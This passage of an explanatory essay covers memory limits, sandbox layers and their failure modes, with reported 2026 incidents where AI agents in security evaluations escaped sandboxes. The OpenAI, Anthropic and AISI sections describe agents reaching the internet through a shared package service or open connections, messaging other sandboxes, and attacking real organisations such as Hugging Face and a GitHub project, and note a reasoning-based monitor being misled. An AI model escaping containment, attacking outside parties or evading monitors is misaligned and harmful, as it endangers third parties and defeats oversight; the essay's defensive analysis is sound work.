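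Holzmann admits that the ten rules may seem "draconian". He reports encouraging results from experimental use at JPL, but no figures. According to JPL's standard, compliance is expected to have no measurable effect on the cost or schedule of new code, but older code takes more effort to convert.

On Linux, a program that calls malloc at start-up can still run short of memory hours later, because the kernel may have assigned addresses without setting aside any physical memory. To prevent this, the program has to write to every page during start-up, or the administrator has to choose the strict overcommit policy.

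Fixed allocation also depends on being able to inspect the code and reject any that breaks the rule. It suits software written by a disciplined team, and the seL4 kernel manages its own memory similarly. But the rule can't restrain a program whose author ignored it, or an agent that writes and runs new code, so those still need a limit enforced from outside.

### Memory that a limit doesn't count

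Even a group limit misses some memory. Heo describes the kernel's accounting as "not completely water-tight", though it tracks all the major uses, including program data, cached files, many of the kernel's own records and the buffers for ordinary network connections.

By default, memory.max doesn't count huge pages that a program takes from a pool set aside by an administrator. These pages are much larger than 4 KiB and speed up programs that use a lot of memory. They have a separate limit, which is also off by default.

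Memory on a graphics processor also has its own limit. This matters for AI models because their weights are usually in that memory while they run. A memory.max of 10 GiB would not stop a process from filling the 80 GiB of memory on a graphics processor.

If programs in different groups use the same memory, such as the cached copy of a file, the kernel charges it to only one of the groups, and an administrator can't be sure which. A program can therefore use a large file while the memory counts towards another group's limit. When a process moves to a new group, the memory it has already been charged for still counts against the old one.

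The largest gap in a program's memory limit is often another service that stores data for it. Suppose a program with a cap of 1 GiB stores 20 GiB in an in-memory database. The database's process requests that memory, so the kernel counts it against the database's control group, and the program stays well under its cap. If the database is on the same machine, capping its group too protects the machine, but the database may then fail for all its users. A quota for each user inside the database would be better. If the database is on another machine, no local memory limit applies to it.

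### Other resources need their own limits

A memory limit also doesn't stop a program from using up other resources. A fork bomb, a program that does nothing but start copies of itself, can reach the maximum number of processes a machine allows before it reaches a memory limit. Linux therefore limits the number of processes separately, along with several other resources.

| Resource | Limit on one process | Limit on a control group |
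|---|---|---|
| Number of processes | Counted per user | pids.max |
| Processor time | Total seconds | cpu.max, a share of each period |
| Speed of disk access | None | io.max |
| Disk space | Size of each file only | None |
| Graphics memory | None | dmem.max |
| Ordinary network traffic | None | None |

Several per-process limits have the same flaw as RLIMIT_AS. A 60-second limit on processor time eventually kills a process that exceeds it, but each child starts its own count from zero. A 1 GiB cap on file size doesn't limit the number of files. To limit disk space, an administrator needs file-system quotas or a separate disk partition. Memory limits don't restrict network traffic, because a program can send a lot of data while holding only a few kilobytes of it in memory at a time. To limit traffic, the administrator needs a firewall or Linux's traffic-control tools.

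## What a memory limit does and does not restrict

If an operator enforces a memory limit perfectly, a program in theory can't run forever without repeating itself. In practice this restricts the program very little, and the restriction disappears if the program can store data elsewhere.

### Why a closed machine must halt or repeat

A machine's state is everything in its memory at one moment, including the processor's registers and the program's current position. Each bit is either 0 or 1, so a machine with *n* bits has at most 2^*n* states. Suppose the machine receives no input, stores nothing elsewhere, and always moves from a given state to the same next state. Within 2^*n* steps, it must either halt or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat the same steps forever. A machine with three bits has eight states, so it must halt or start repeating within eight steps.

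This gives little practical safety because 2^*n* grows quickly. A 64-bit counter takes eight bytes and has about 1.8 × 10^19 states. If it steps a billion times a second, it takes about 585 years to return to its starting value. Ten more bits would extend this to about 600,000 years.

The bound also doesn't restrict what a program does before it halts or repeats, and even a program as small as the Slammer worm can do great damage.

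### Trading memory for time

A program can often use less memory by recalculating results instead of storing them. Suppose it must go through the results of a million-step calculation in reverse order, and each result depends on the one before. Storing every result takes room for a million of them. If the program stores only every thousandth result, it can recalculate the results in between, one block of a thousand at a time, and hold only that block in memory. It then needs room for about 2,000 results, 500 times fewer, and takes about two million steps, twice as many. If it stored only the starting value, it would need almost no memory but about 500 billion steps.

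Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that if a multitape Turing machine can solve a problem in *t* steps, another can solve it using memory proportional to √(*t* log *t*). Multitape Turing machines are idealised computers that follow fixed rules and read and write several unlimited tapes one cell at a time. The best earlier result, from the 1970s, was *t*/log *t*, and Williams writes that people had long believed such a large saving was impossible.

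For a calculation of *t* = 10^12 steps, log₂ *t* is about 40, so *t* log *t* is about 4 × 10^13 and its square root is about 6.3 million. The original machine could fill up to a trillion cells, and the earlier result would reduce this to about 25 billion. (These figures leave out constant factors, which the theorem doesn't specify.)

The proof divides the calculation into blocks of consecutive steps, here about 160,000 blocks of 6.3 million steps each. Each block depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks, so the dependencies form a tree with the final result at its root. Storing a block's results at every level of the tree would again require about a trillion units of memory (160,000 × 6.3 million). Williams avoids this with a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that reuses the same memory at different levels. It needs room for only a few blocks, plus a small amount of memory for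 each level.

The method is very slow because it recalculates the same blocks over and over, and its running time grows exponentially with the memory it uses. With 6.3 million bits, the number of possible states has about 1.9 million digits, so the calculation would never finish in practice. Williams could extend the theorem to machines that can jump to any memory address, as real computers do, only if the sequence of addresses doesn't depend on the data.

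No program will escape a real memory limit in this way. But the theorem shows that a calculation can take a trillion steps while using far fewer than a trillion bits of memory. An operator who wants to prevent a long calculation should therefore limit processor time as well as memory.

No method can tell in advance, for every program, whether it will halt. A program limited to *k* bits has a finite number of states, so a method can check whether it will halt, but Williams also shows that in the worst case the number of steps this takes on a multitape machine must grow almost as fast as *k*². For a limit of 1 GB, *k*² is about 6.4 × 10^19, or about 2,000 years of work at a billion steps a second. Computer scientists generally expect the check to need far more steps than that.

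Catalytic computation is another way to save memory. A program borrows memory that is already full of someone else's data, changes the data reversibly, and restores it when it finishes. For instance, it might add a number to the data and later subtract it. This lets the program solve some problems that, as far as anyone knows, it couldn't solve with its own small memory alone. On an ordinary computer, the kernel stops a process from borrowing another process's memory unless the two share it.

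### Storage outside the limit

A memory limit no longer bounds the number of possible states once a program can write data outside its memory and read it back. With 1 GB of memory, for example, a program can sort a 1,000 GB file by sorting one piece at a time, saving each piece to disk, and then merging the pieces. The disk holds most of the data, so the machine's state includes the disk too.

A program can use almost any service as extra memory, not just a database. It can save notes as draft emails or calendar entries. It can also send a difficult problem to another machine, which uses its own memory and processing to work out a short answer and send it back. A program that can send data but never receive any gains no memory this way.

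The rule that a program must halt or repeat no longer holds once the program receives input, because its next state then depends on the input too. The program still can't remember more than *n* bits at a time. To keep its total memory within a fixed limit, an operator has to block or cap every place the program can both write to and read from, which is mainly the job of a sandbox.

AI agents routinely use memory outside their own process. The runtime of a personal agent may need only a few hundred megabytes on the user's computer, while the model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes in a data centre. Capping the runtime's memory would not make the model less capable. When a task is too long for the model to process at once, the agent can also keep notes in a file and read them later.

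### Capping an AI's memory to limit its intelligence

Stunting, one of the methods on Bostrom's list, means limiting an AI system's cognitive abilities. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed doing this partly by restricting the system's hardware. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted such a system to be no more capable than an average person, so they looked for human limits to copy.

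| Resource | Estimate for a person | Proposed limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 10^12 to 10^15 bits | About 10 Mb, with anything over 10 Gb considered unsafe |
| Working memory | Five to nine items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Processing | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Added delays, which grow with the complexity of a decision |
| Clock speed | About 200 cycles a second for a neuron | No figure, since so slow a clock might prevent the AI from working in real time |

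The lower storage figure comes from Alan Turing, who in 1950 thought 10^7 bits might be a practical capacity for a machine that could pass for a person in conversation. The upper figure comes from English Wikipedia, which was about 12 GB of compressed text when Trazzi and Yampolskiy wrote. They feared that an AI with permanent access to all of it would know more than people do. They don't distinguish consistently between bits and bytes, so each figure could be off by a factor of eight.

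The human brain's capacity is a poor guide to a safe limit. A pocket calculator has far less memory than a brain but is much better at arithmetic. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise this problem for processing speed. Evolution didn't necessarily give the brain the most efficient methods, so an AI might achieve more than a person with the same number of operations.

They also admit that hardware limits fail if the system can buy computing power online or change its own structure. To prevent this, they suggest programming the system not to rewrite its code, or encrypting the code. They argue that the system could not persuade people to remove these restrictions because it would be no more intelligent than a person. But people often persuade one another to break security rules, and the argument assumes that the limits have already kept the system's intelligence at a human level.

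Trazzi and Yampolskiy say that it may be impossible to build a generally intelligent system under such heavy restrictions, and that their approach gives no way to build a safe superintelligence later. Their proposal is therefore best read as a list of resources that someone might restrict rather than a tested design.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a current AI model needs is easier to calculate. If a model has *N* parameters and each takes *q* bits, its weights take *Nq*/8 bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format. Developers can shrink the model by quantization, rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits. At 4 bits, each parameter can have only 16 values and the weights take 35 GB. The model usually loses a little accuracy at 4 bits and much more with further rounding.

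These sizes don't fit the 2018 limits well. A model with 135 million parameters is very small by current standards but takes 68 MB at 4 bits, far more than the proposed 10 Mb. A model with nine billion parameters, like the one Anthropic ran on several kinds of household hardware, takes 4.5 GB, which is below the "unsafe" level if that level is in gigabytes, as the comparison with Wikipedia implies.

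An inference engine also needs memory for the text it is processing. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, needs about 0.33 MB for each token (a word or part of a word), so a text of 100,000 tokens adds about 33 GB. If a cap leaves little room beyond the weights, the model can still run, but it can't process as much text or serve as many users at once.

A model can run even under a memory cap smaller than its weights, because the inference engine can read them from a disk in pieces. Many models use nearly all their weights for every token. Trazzi and Yampolskiy give typical speeds of 10 GB a second for memory and 100 MB a second for a hard drive. At these speeds, reading 35 GB of weights takes 3.5 seconds from memory and almost six minutes from the drive. A 500-token answer would take at least half an hour with the weights in memory and two days with them on the drive. Solid-state drives are much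 faster than hard drives, and some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the delay can be far shorter.

### How quickly models of equal ability shrink

A memory cap that excludes an ability today may not exclude it next year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast this happens. It uses a series of small reference models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with size. A model's "capability density" is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number the model actually has. For example, a model with three billion parameters that performs like a reference model with nine billion has a density of 3.

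Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open models from their scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama model, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend they named the densing law. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, the published version covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls to about one eleventh in a year.

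A larger data set gives a similar rate. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. The two studies use some of the same or closely related benchmarks, so their results may share errors. Puri notes that developers may tune their models for benchmarks without making them more useful. Xiao and colleagues warn that test questions may have been in some models' training data. Their team also develops the MiniCPM models, one of which was among the densest in their study.

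Prices suggest a somewhat slower rate, so the densing law may overstate the practical gain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, and part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and economic forces rather than more efficient models. However, price isn't an exact measure of model size.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming graphics card match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay may be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks.

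The result also depends on the task. In one of the most extreme comparisons, *Beyond Scaling* (2026) reports that a model with four billion parameters performed about as well as one with 671 billion on structured tests of finding information and using tools. But small models remain well behind in open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions, and tasks that need deep knowledge of the world.

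### Facts are harder to compress than skills

The strongest evidence against a general densing law comes from tests of factual knowledge. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that better training can compress a skill such as reasoning but not a collection of unrelated facts. Nobody can deduce the founding year of an obscure university from other knowledge, so a model has to store about nine bits to know it. Li cites earlier research that found models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

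Li tested models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. If the densing law applied to facts, the share of correct answers from models of the same size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models with known release dates, the share rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

A memory limit can therefore exclude detailed factual knowledge for much longer than it can exclude a skill. If a model stores two to four bits of information per parameter, it would need about 24 to 48 billion parameters to store 12 GB of compressed text. A 4 GB cap leaves room for only eight billion parameters at 4-bit precision, and better training methods would do little to change this. But a small model can look up facts if it has web access or a copy of the text on disk. Li notes that looking up a fact can work when the model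 fails to recall it.

### How long a fixed cap would exclude an ability

Suppose the memory needed for an ability halves every *h* months. If the ability needs *M* gigabytes now, a cap of *C* gigabytes excludes it for *h* × log₂(*M*/*C*) months. The table assumes an ability that now requires a model with about a trillion parameters, or 512 GB at 4 bits per parameter. It counts only the weights, which must all fit in memory at once.

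| Cap | Halvings needed | If each takes 3.5 months | If each takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB | 3 | 10.5 months | 3 years |
| 16 GB | 5 | 17.5 months | 5 years |
| 4 GB | 7 | 24.5 months | 7 years |

At the densing law's rate, the memory needed for a given ability halves every 3.5 months, so cutting the cap to a quarter would exclude that ability for only seven more months. A regulator who wanted to keep excluding it would have to keep halving the cap at the same rate, which would soon exclude most other software too.

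The densing law describes past models, so nobody knows how long the trend will last. Xiao and colleagues expect it to continue for a considerable time because companies are investing heavily. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that spending more on computing power brings ever smaller gains, so models made on small budgets will approach the best ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) leaves open whether the gap between cheap open models and expensive private ones will shrink or widen.

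The calculation also leaves out time spent reasoning, which Xiao and colleagues did not include in their measure of density. Models often do better on hard problems when they can produce more text before answering, so a small model may partly make up for its size by reasoning for longer.

A program may not be able to shrink itself to fit under a memory cap. Xiao and colleagues looked at several models that developers had compressed by removing parts of a larger model or by training a smaller one to imitate it. All but one had a lower density than the original, possibly because the developers hadn't trained them long enough. Much of the progress behind the densing law came from training new models on more and better data, which takes far more computing power than a large model confined to a small machine would have.

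### Where a memory cap is useful

A memory cap's most reliable benefit is stopping runaway memory use. A program that leaks 1 MB a second would fill a 16 GB machine in about four and a half hours. With a 1 GB cap, it would run out of memory after 17 minutes and other programs would keep running.

A memory cap also makes a large program more expensive to run and harder to hide from the machines' owner. On machines that limit each job to 32 GB, running a 512 GB model at full speed would take at least 16 jobs with fast connections between them.

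Some programs can't run in much less memory without becoming impractically slow, and a memory cap blocks these for as long as it stays in force. Cryptographers designed some password-protection functions, such as Argon2, so that computing them with much less memory takes far more time. For most other programs, including AI models, nobody has shown that a smaller version is impossible, so a cap that blocks today's version might not block a later one.

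A cap for everyone is much harder to choose than a cap for one program. Puri estimated the computing power needed for disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning fraud and similar schemes that use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough for any of these schemes if models of that size are good enough. Puri says this is not fully proven. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system needed more computing power than any of the schemes. Limits on computing power low enough to prevent the schemes would therefore also block a lot of legitimate work, and a general limit on memory probably would too.

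An operator who limits one program's memory usually knows how much it should need. If a bookkeeping script normally uses 200 MB, a cap of 400 MB leaves it enough room. If an agent then rewrites the script to run a 4.5 GB model, the model won't fit under the cap, and blocking the script's access to large files would prevent it from reading the weights from disk rather than holding them in memory.

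## How a sandbox is enforced and where it breaks

Blocking a script's access to large files is a simple form of sandboxing. A full sandbox blocks everything that isn't on a list of permitted actions, and operators can enforce that list at several levels, from a kernel setting to a separate computer in a locked room.

### Layers of isolation

| Layer | What enforces it | Trusted computing base | What the program can still reach |
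|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Processor and kernel | The whole kernel | The user's files, the network, every system call |
| System-call filter | Kernel | The whole kernel, but the program can reach less of it | Anything the permitted calls can do |
| Container | Kernel | The whole kernel and the software that sets up containers | Listed files and networks, most system calls |
| Virtual machine | Processor and hypervisor | The hypervisor, its imitation devices and often a kernel beneath them | Its own kernel, the imitation devices, permitted networks |
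| Separate computer | Physical separation | Network equipment and the firmware of attached devices | The whole machine and any network it is on |
| No network | The missing connection | The people who carry data in and out | Whatever people bring in, and whoever reads the output |

The processor keeps an ordinary process out of other processes' memory, but the process normally has all the permissions of the user who started it, so a game can delete its player's tax records. The boundary between processes also depends on the kernel, and the Linux kernel's source code has grown to about 40 million lines. Most of those lines support hardware that a given machine doesn't have, but the rest is still far too much for anyone to verify completely, so it fails Anderson's condition about size.

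A system-call filter limits how much of the kernel a program can reach. Before starting the program, the operator gives the kernel a short set of rules, which the kernel applies to every call the program makes. The program can't remove the rules, and its child processes inherit them. Linux has more than 300 system calls. A program that only decodes photos needs only a handful, while an agent that installs software and runs new code needs most of them. The filter can check a call's number and arguments but can't read text that an argument points to, so it can block all file opening but can't allow or refuse files by name.

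In a container, the kernel gives a group of processes its own file tree, process list and set of network connections, so the processes cannot refer to most things outside. Tools such as Docker combine this with a control group and a system-call filter. Containers start quickly and need little extra memory, but all the containers on a machine use the same kernel, so one kernel flaw may compromise all of them.

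A virtual machine has its own kernel. With help from the processor, a program called a hypervisor presents that kernel with what looks like a complete computer. A program that takes over the kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks and network cards. This software varies in size. Firecracker, which Amazon built to imitate only a few devices, had about 50,000 lines of code when the company described it in 2020, while the general-purpose QEMU had more than a million.

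A separate computer shares no processor or memory with anything else, but a program run on it can still affect later jobs. If a program alters the firmware, the software stored in the machine's chips, the change can survive a complete reinstallation.

If the computer is disconnected from every network, that boundary no longer depends on software. For an AI agent, the model must also move to servers on the disconnected side that can run it, since a link to a data centre would be an opening in the sandbox.

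*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes sandboxes built from containers, filters and hypervisors as "operationally audited rather than formally verified", meaning that people inspect and test them but have not proved them correct. Using several layers helps against errors in any one of them, but not if the operator has left a way through them all.

### Four kinds of failure

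Sandboxes fail in four main ways, and a stronger wall prevents only some of them.

- The enforcing software has a flaw. The operator's rules are right, but an error in the kernel or hypervisor lets the program break them.
- The configuration is wrong. The software correctly enforces rules that the operator didn't mean to write, such as one that leaves the internet connected.
- A permitted service reaches further than the operator intended. For example, a program with no internet access may be allowed to use a printing service that can also send email.
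- Two sandboxes share a component, such as a disk or a service, through which a program in one can affect or contact a program in the other.

A password or access token stored inside the sandbox easily causes the third kind of failure, because the program can then reach everything it unlocks. The four personal agents that Pirch and colleagues tested have the fourth kind of problem inside the agent itself, because they all put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. Text from an unfamiliar web page therefore sits beside the user's instructions. Pirch and colleagues also found that running these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, so ordinary users are likely to get the settings wrong.

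### Copy Fail

A flaw in the software that enforces a sandbox can go unnoticed for years. On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail, an error in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain full administrator rights. It affected nearly every major version of Linux released since 2017, according to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). Theori traced it to the combination of three kernel changes, made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, that were each reasonable on their own.

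This helps explain why nobody caught it. Reviewers usually look at one change at a time, but a thousand changes can form about 166 million groups of three. Only a small kernel has few enough combinations for people to check them all.

The usual extra layers gave less protection than administrators might have expected. Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* notes that the default system-call filter in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, didn't block the call involved. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) advised administrators to repair shared machines and container hosts as soon as possible. A virtual machine would have been a better barrier, since administrator rights inside it don't include control of the hypervisor.

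The Linux security team learned of the flaw on 23 March, and the developers added a fix fairly quickly, on 1 April, according to UCLA (2026). But a working demonstration was public within a day of the disclosure, and there were reports of real attacks by 30 April. An organisation that installed updates once a month could easily have remained exposed for weeks after the demonstration became public.

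For nine years, a container's good record meant only that its owner knew of nobody who had found this gap. Theori's researcher found it using AI-assisted analysis. Similar tools will help defenders find old flaws, but an agent inside a sandbox may be able to do the same analysis.

### OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026

The best-documented escape of AI agents involved three of the four kinds of failure. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents' code ran in isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and that OpenAI disabled internet access for some tasks. To let agents install software, the company gave the sandboxes access to an internal service that stored software packages. That service had its own internet connection for fetching new packages, and many sandboxes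 shared the same copy of it.

The permitted service therefore had wider access than the sandboxes that shared it, and it had previously unknown flaws. Agents used it to reach the internet and to exchange messages with agents in other sandboxes. Some then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face directly. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) takes these figures from an outside review by the research organisation METR, and notes that people had thought only one or two agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and its collaborator, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The counts therefore leave out what agents did in May and June, and their activity inside OpenAI's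 own networks after 13 July.

The design of the test probably made agents more likely to try to get out of the sandbox. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had correctly solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can't find a solution inside the sandbox, and doesn't give up, has more reason to look outside.

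OpenAI blames the package service, not the boundary around each virtual machine. That boundary was still at risk because, by 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the virtual machines. They had approached the systems that enforce the boundary from outside rather than breaking through it from within.

Accounts give different discovery dates because people at the two companies discovered different things.

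| Date in 2026 | Discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the package service breaks down, but misses the wider problem |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
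| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

The reported dates of the attack differ for a similar reason. Hugging Face dates it from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), while Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives 11 to 13 July for the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's timeline fits both, since its agents began exploring outside services on 9 July and got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

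The incident is weak evidence of how often a model in ordinary use would do this. The models had been assigned to exploit software, and OpenAI had left out many of the protections in its customers' versions. The company later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make attacks on its infrastructure over 100 times less frequent in this test. It also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both findings itself, in hindsight. Its account doesn't include the total number of test runs, so readers can't calculate a rate from the 700 agents.

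### Anthropic's open connections

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests for runs in which a model had reached the internet. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of a different organisation. The incidents spanned six runs, and in four of them the model attacked the same organisation.

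The sandbox failed because it was misconfigured. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the tests. The models didn't have to break through anything to get out. Neither company knew about the open connection until the review, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions.

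Six of the 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about 0.004%. The chance that a badly configured sandbox leads to an intrusion may be higher, because the 141,006 were runs in which Anthropic thought a model *could* have obtained internet access. If, hypothetically, only 600 of them had really been online, the rate among those would have been 1%.

In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had also missed a set of runs with internet access. Among them it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million records, including ones unrelated to security. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those more closely and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but most of those records came from work in which an attack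 was never likely, and the rate can change by a factor of several thousand depending on which records are counted, even if the sandboxes stay the same.

The same outside company had built all four tests, so the seven runs were not independent either. The runs resemble a shared failure among off switches more than seven separate accidents.

Once the connection was open, the outcome depended on the model. One model carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, while another stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic later reran the second model from points in the same record and found that it usually continued, so it may have stopped by luck. In a simulated test that could only be solved by going outside the permitted area, the model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns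 that these results may not carry over to the real world. It also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been disconnected as planned.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI, by contrast, had opened the connection on purpose. It was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge, and it let the agents download tools from the internet, as a human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's human maintainer rejected it, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

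| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The overall share is 8%, about 1,900 times Anthropic's 0.004%. AISI's sandbox wasn't 1,900 times worse, however. Its share is based on a small number of runs that all had an open connection and a hard security task. The ten runs also weren't ten separate failures, since most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used what it had left, so GitHub connected runs that were supposed to be separate.

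AISI ran the agents in virtual machines to keep them away from its other systems, and that boundary held. This is rather weak evidence that virtual machines can contain agents, because no agent tried to break out of one. The agents could already reach everything they needed through the permitted connection.

The institute had also disabled the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because some agents with correct instructions behaved the same way. It can't yet say how likely such actions are elsewhere. In a follow-up published in October, Anthropic restarted the models from one point in the record. With the same open connection, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and three other models in 0% to 13%, according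 to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

Developers have since reported more cases. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. This opinion article is by the co-founder of a security company that sells protection against such incidents, and his own tally is over 80. Neither count comes with the number of runs that had no incident.

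### Measures against flaws in the enforcing software

Operators can't remove flaws that nobody has found, but they can limit how much flawed code a program can reach. They can switch off kernel features that a job doesn't need, install fixes within days, and put containers inside virtual machines so that a program needs two different flaws to get out. OpenAI is also using its own models to continually attack its sandboxes in simulation.

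The extra layer uses memory and slows programs down. If each virtual machine needs 256 MB for its own kernel and services, a thousand sandboxes need 256 GB before they do any work. Frequent updates require restarting machines, which interrupts jobs that run for days. The added expense is usually small compared with the cost of running a large model, so running an agent's untrusted code in a bare container is a poor way for a company to save money.

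### Measures against wrong configurations

A test that takes seconds would catch many wrong settings. Before each job, a small program inside the sandbox tries to reach several outside addresses, and if any attempt succeeds, the job doesn't start. This test would probably have caught Anthropic's open connections, which the models could use directly, but it would probably have missed OpenAI's problem, because the only way out was through a service with flaws that nobody at the company knew about.

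Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have revealed its error sooner. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual filters. The main drawbacks of these precautions are extra staff time and slower tests.

Monitoring that relies on the model's own reasoning is a weaker check than a record of network traffic, which doesn't depend on that reasoning. Anthropic tried new monitors of this type on the records of the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

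### Measures against permitted services that reach too far

Each permitted service needs its own limits. In October 2026, the United States agencies for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber defence (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary advice for companies that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the advice recommends giving agents only the access they need and sending their traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations. It also tells companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit wrong settings and flaws.

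The simplest way to supply a sandbox with software packages is a fixed, read-only collection with no outward connection. Someone has to keep it up to date, and any task that needs a missing package will fail. Access tokens should expire quickly and grant only the access one job needs. The TechRadar article points out that killing a process isn't enough if its tokens remain valid.

Blocking internet access makes tests of dangerous abilities somewhat less realistic, so a tester may conclude that a model is less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. AISI now plans detailed network controls for these tests and requires staff to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default. That seems the right compromise, because the tester benefits from the added realism while people outside the test bear the risk.

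### Measures against shared components

The most thorough remedy is to give each sandbox its own copy of everything and destroy the copy after the job. The American agencies recommend such single-use infrastructure, but it can require a lot of memory. If a package service needs 2 GB, separate copies for 1,200 agents need 2.4 TB, and each copy starts without the stored files that make a shared one fast. A shared service that agents can read but not write to needs much less memory and prevents them from leaving files for one another, although they may still be able to signal in less obvious ways.

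OpenAI has also chosen to separate its networks, so that one compromised job or service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. This limits the damage from all four kinds of failure, but it requires changes throughout a company's systems, which delayed some of OpenAI's research.

The agencies also recommend testing a repair before work resumes. OpenAI had already rebuilt its package service once, after the breakdown in early July. It removed exposed passwords, blocked a known flaw and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet, because the rebuilt service was still shared and had its own internet connection.

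## Information that leaves through permitted and hidden channels

An operator can disconnect a package service, but a sandboxed program needs some outgoing channel to be useful. Conitzer points out that a sandbox that allowed no interaction with the outside would be useful only for testing whether the AI could break out. But once people read a program's output and act on it, the program affects the world through them.

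### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. For example, a company might run a rented tax program on its accounts. If the program miscalculates the tax, the company can use the wrong figures as evidence when it asks for its money back, but it will generally see no sign if the program leaks the accounts.

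Lampson collected examples of possible leaks and sorted the channels they use into three kinds.

- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for using it.
- **Covert channels** are effects that nobody meant to carry information, such as how heavily the program loads the computer.

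Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.

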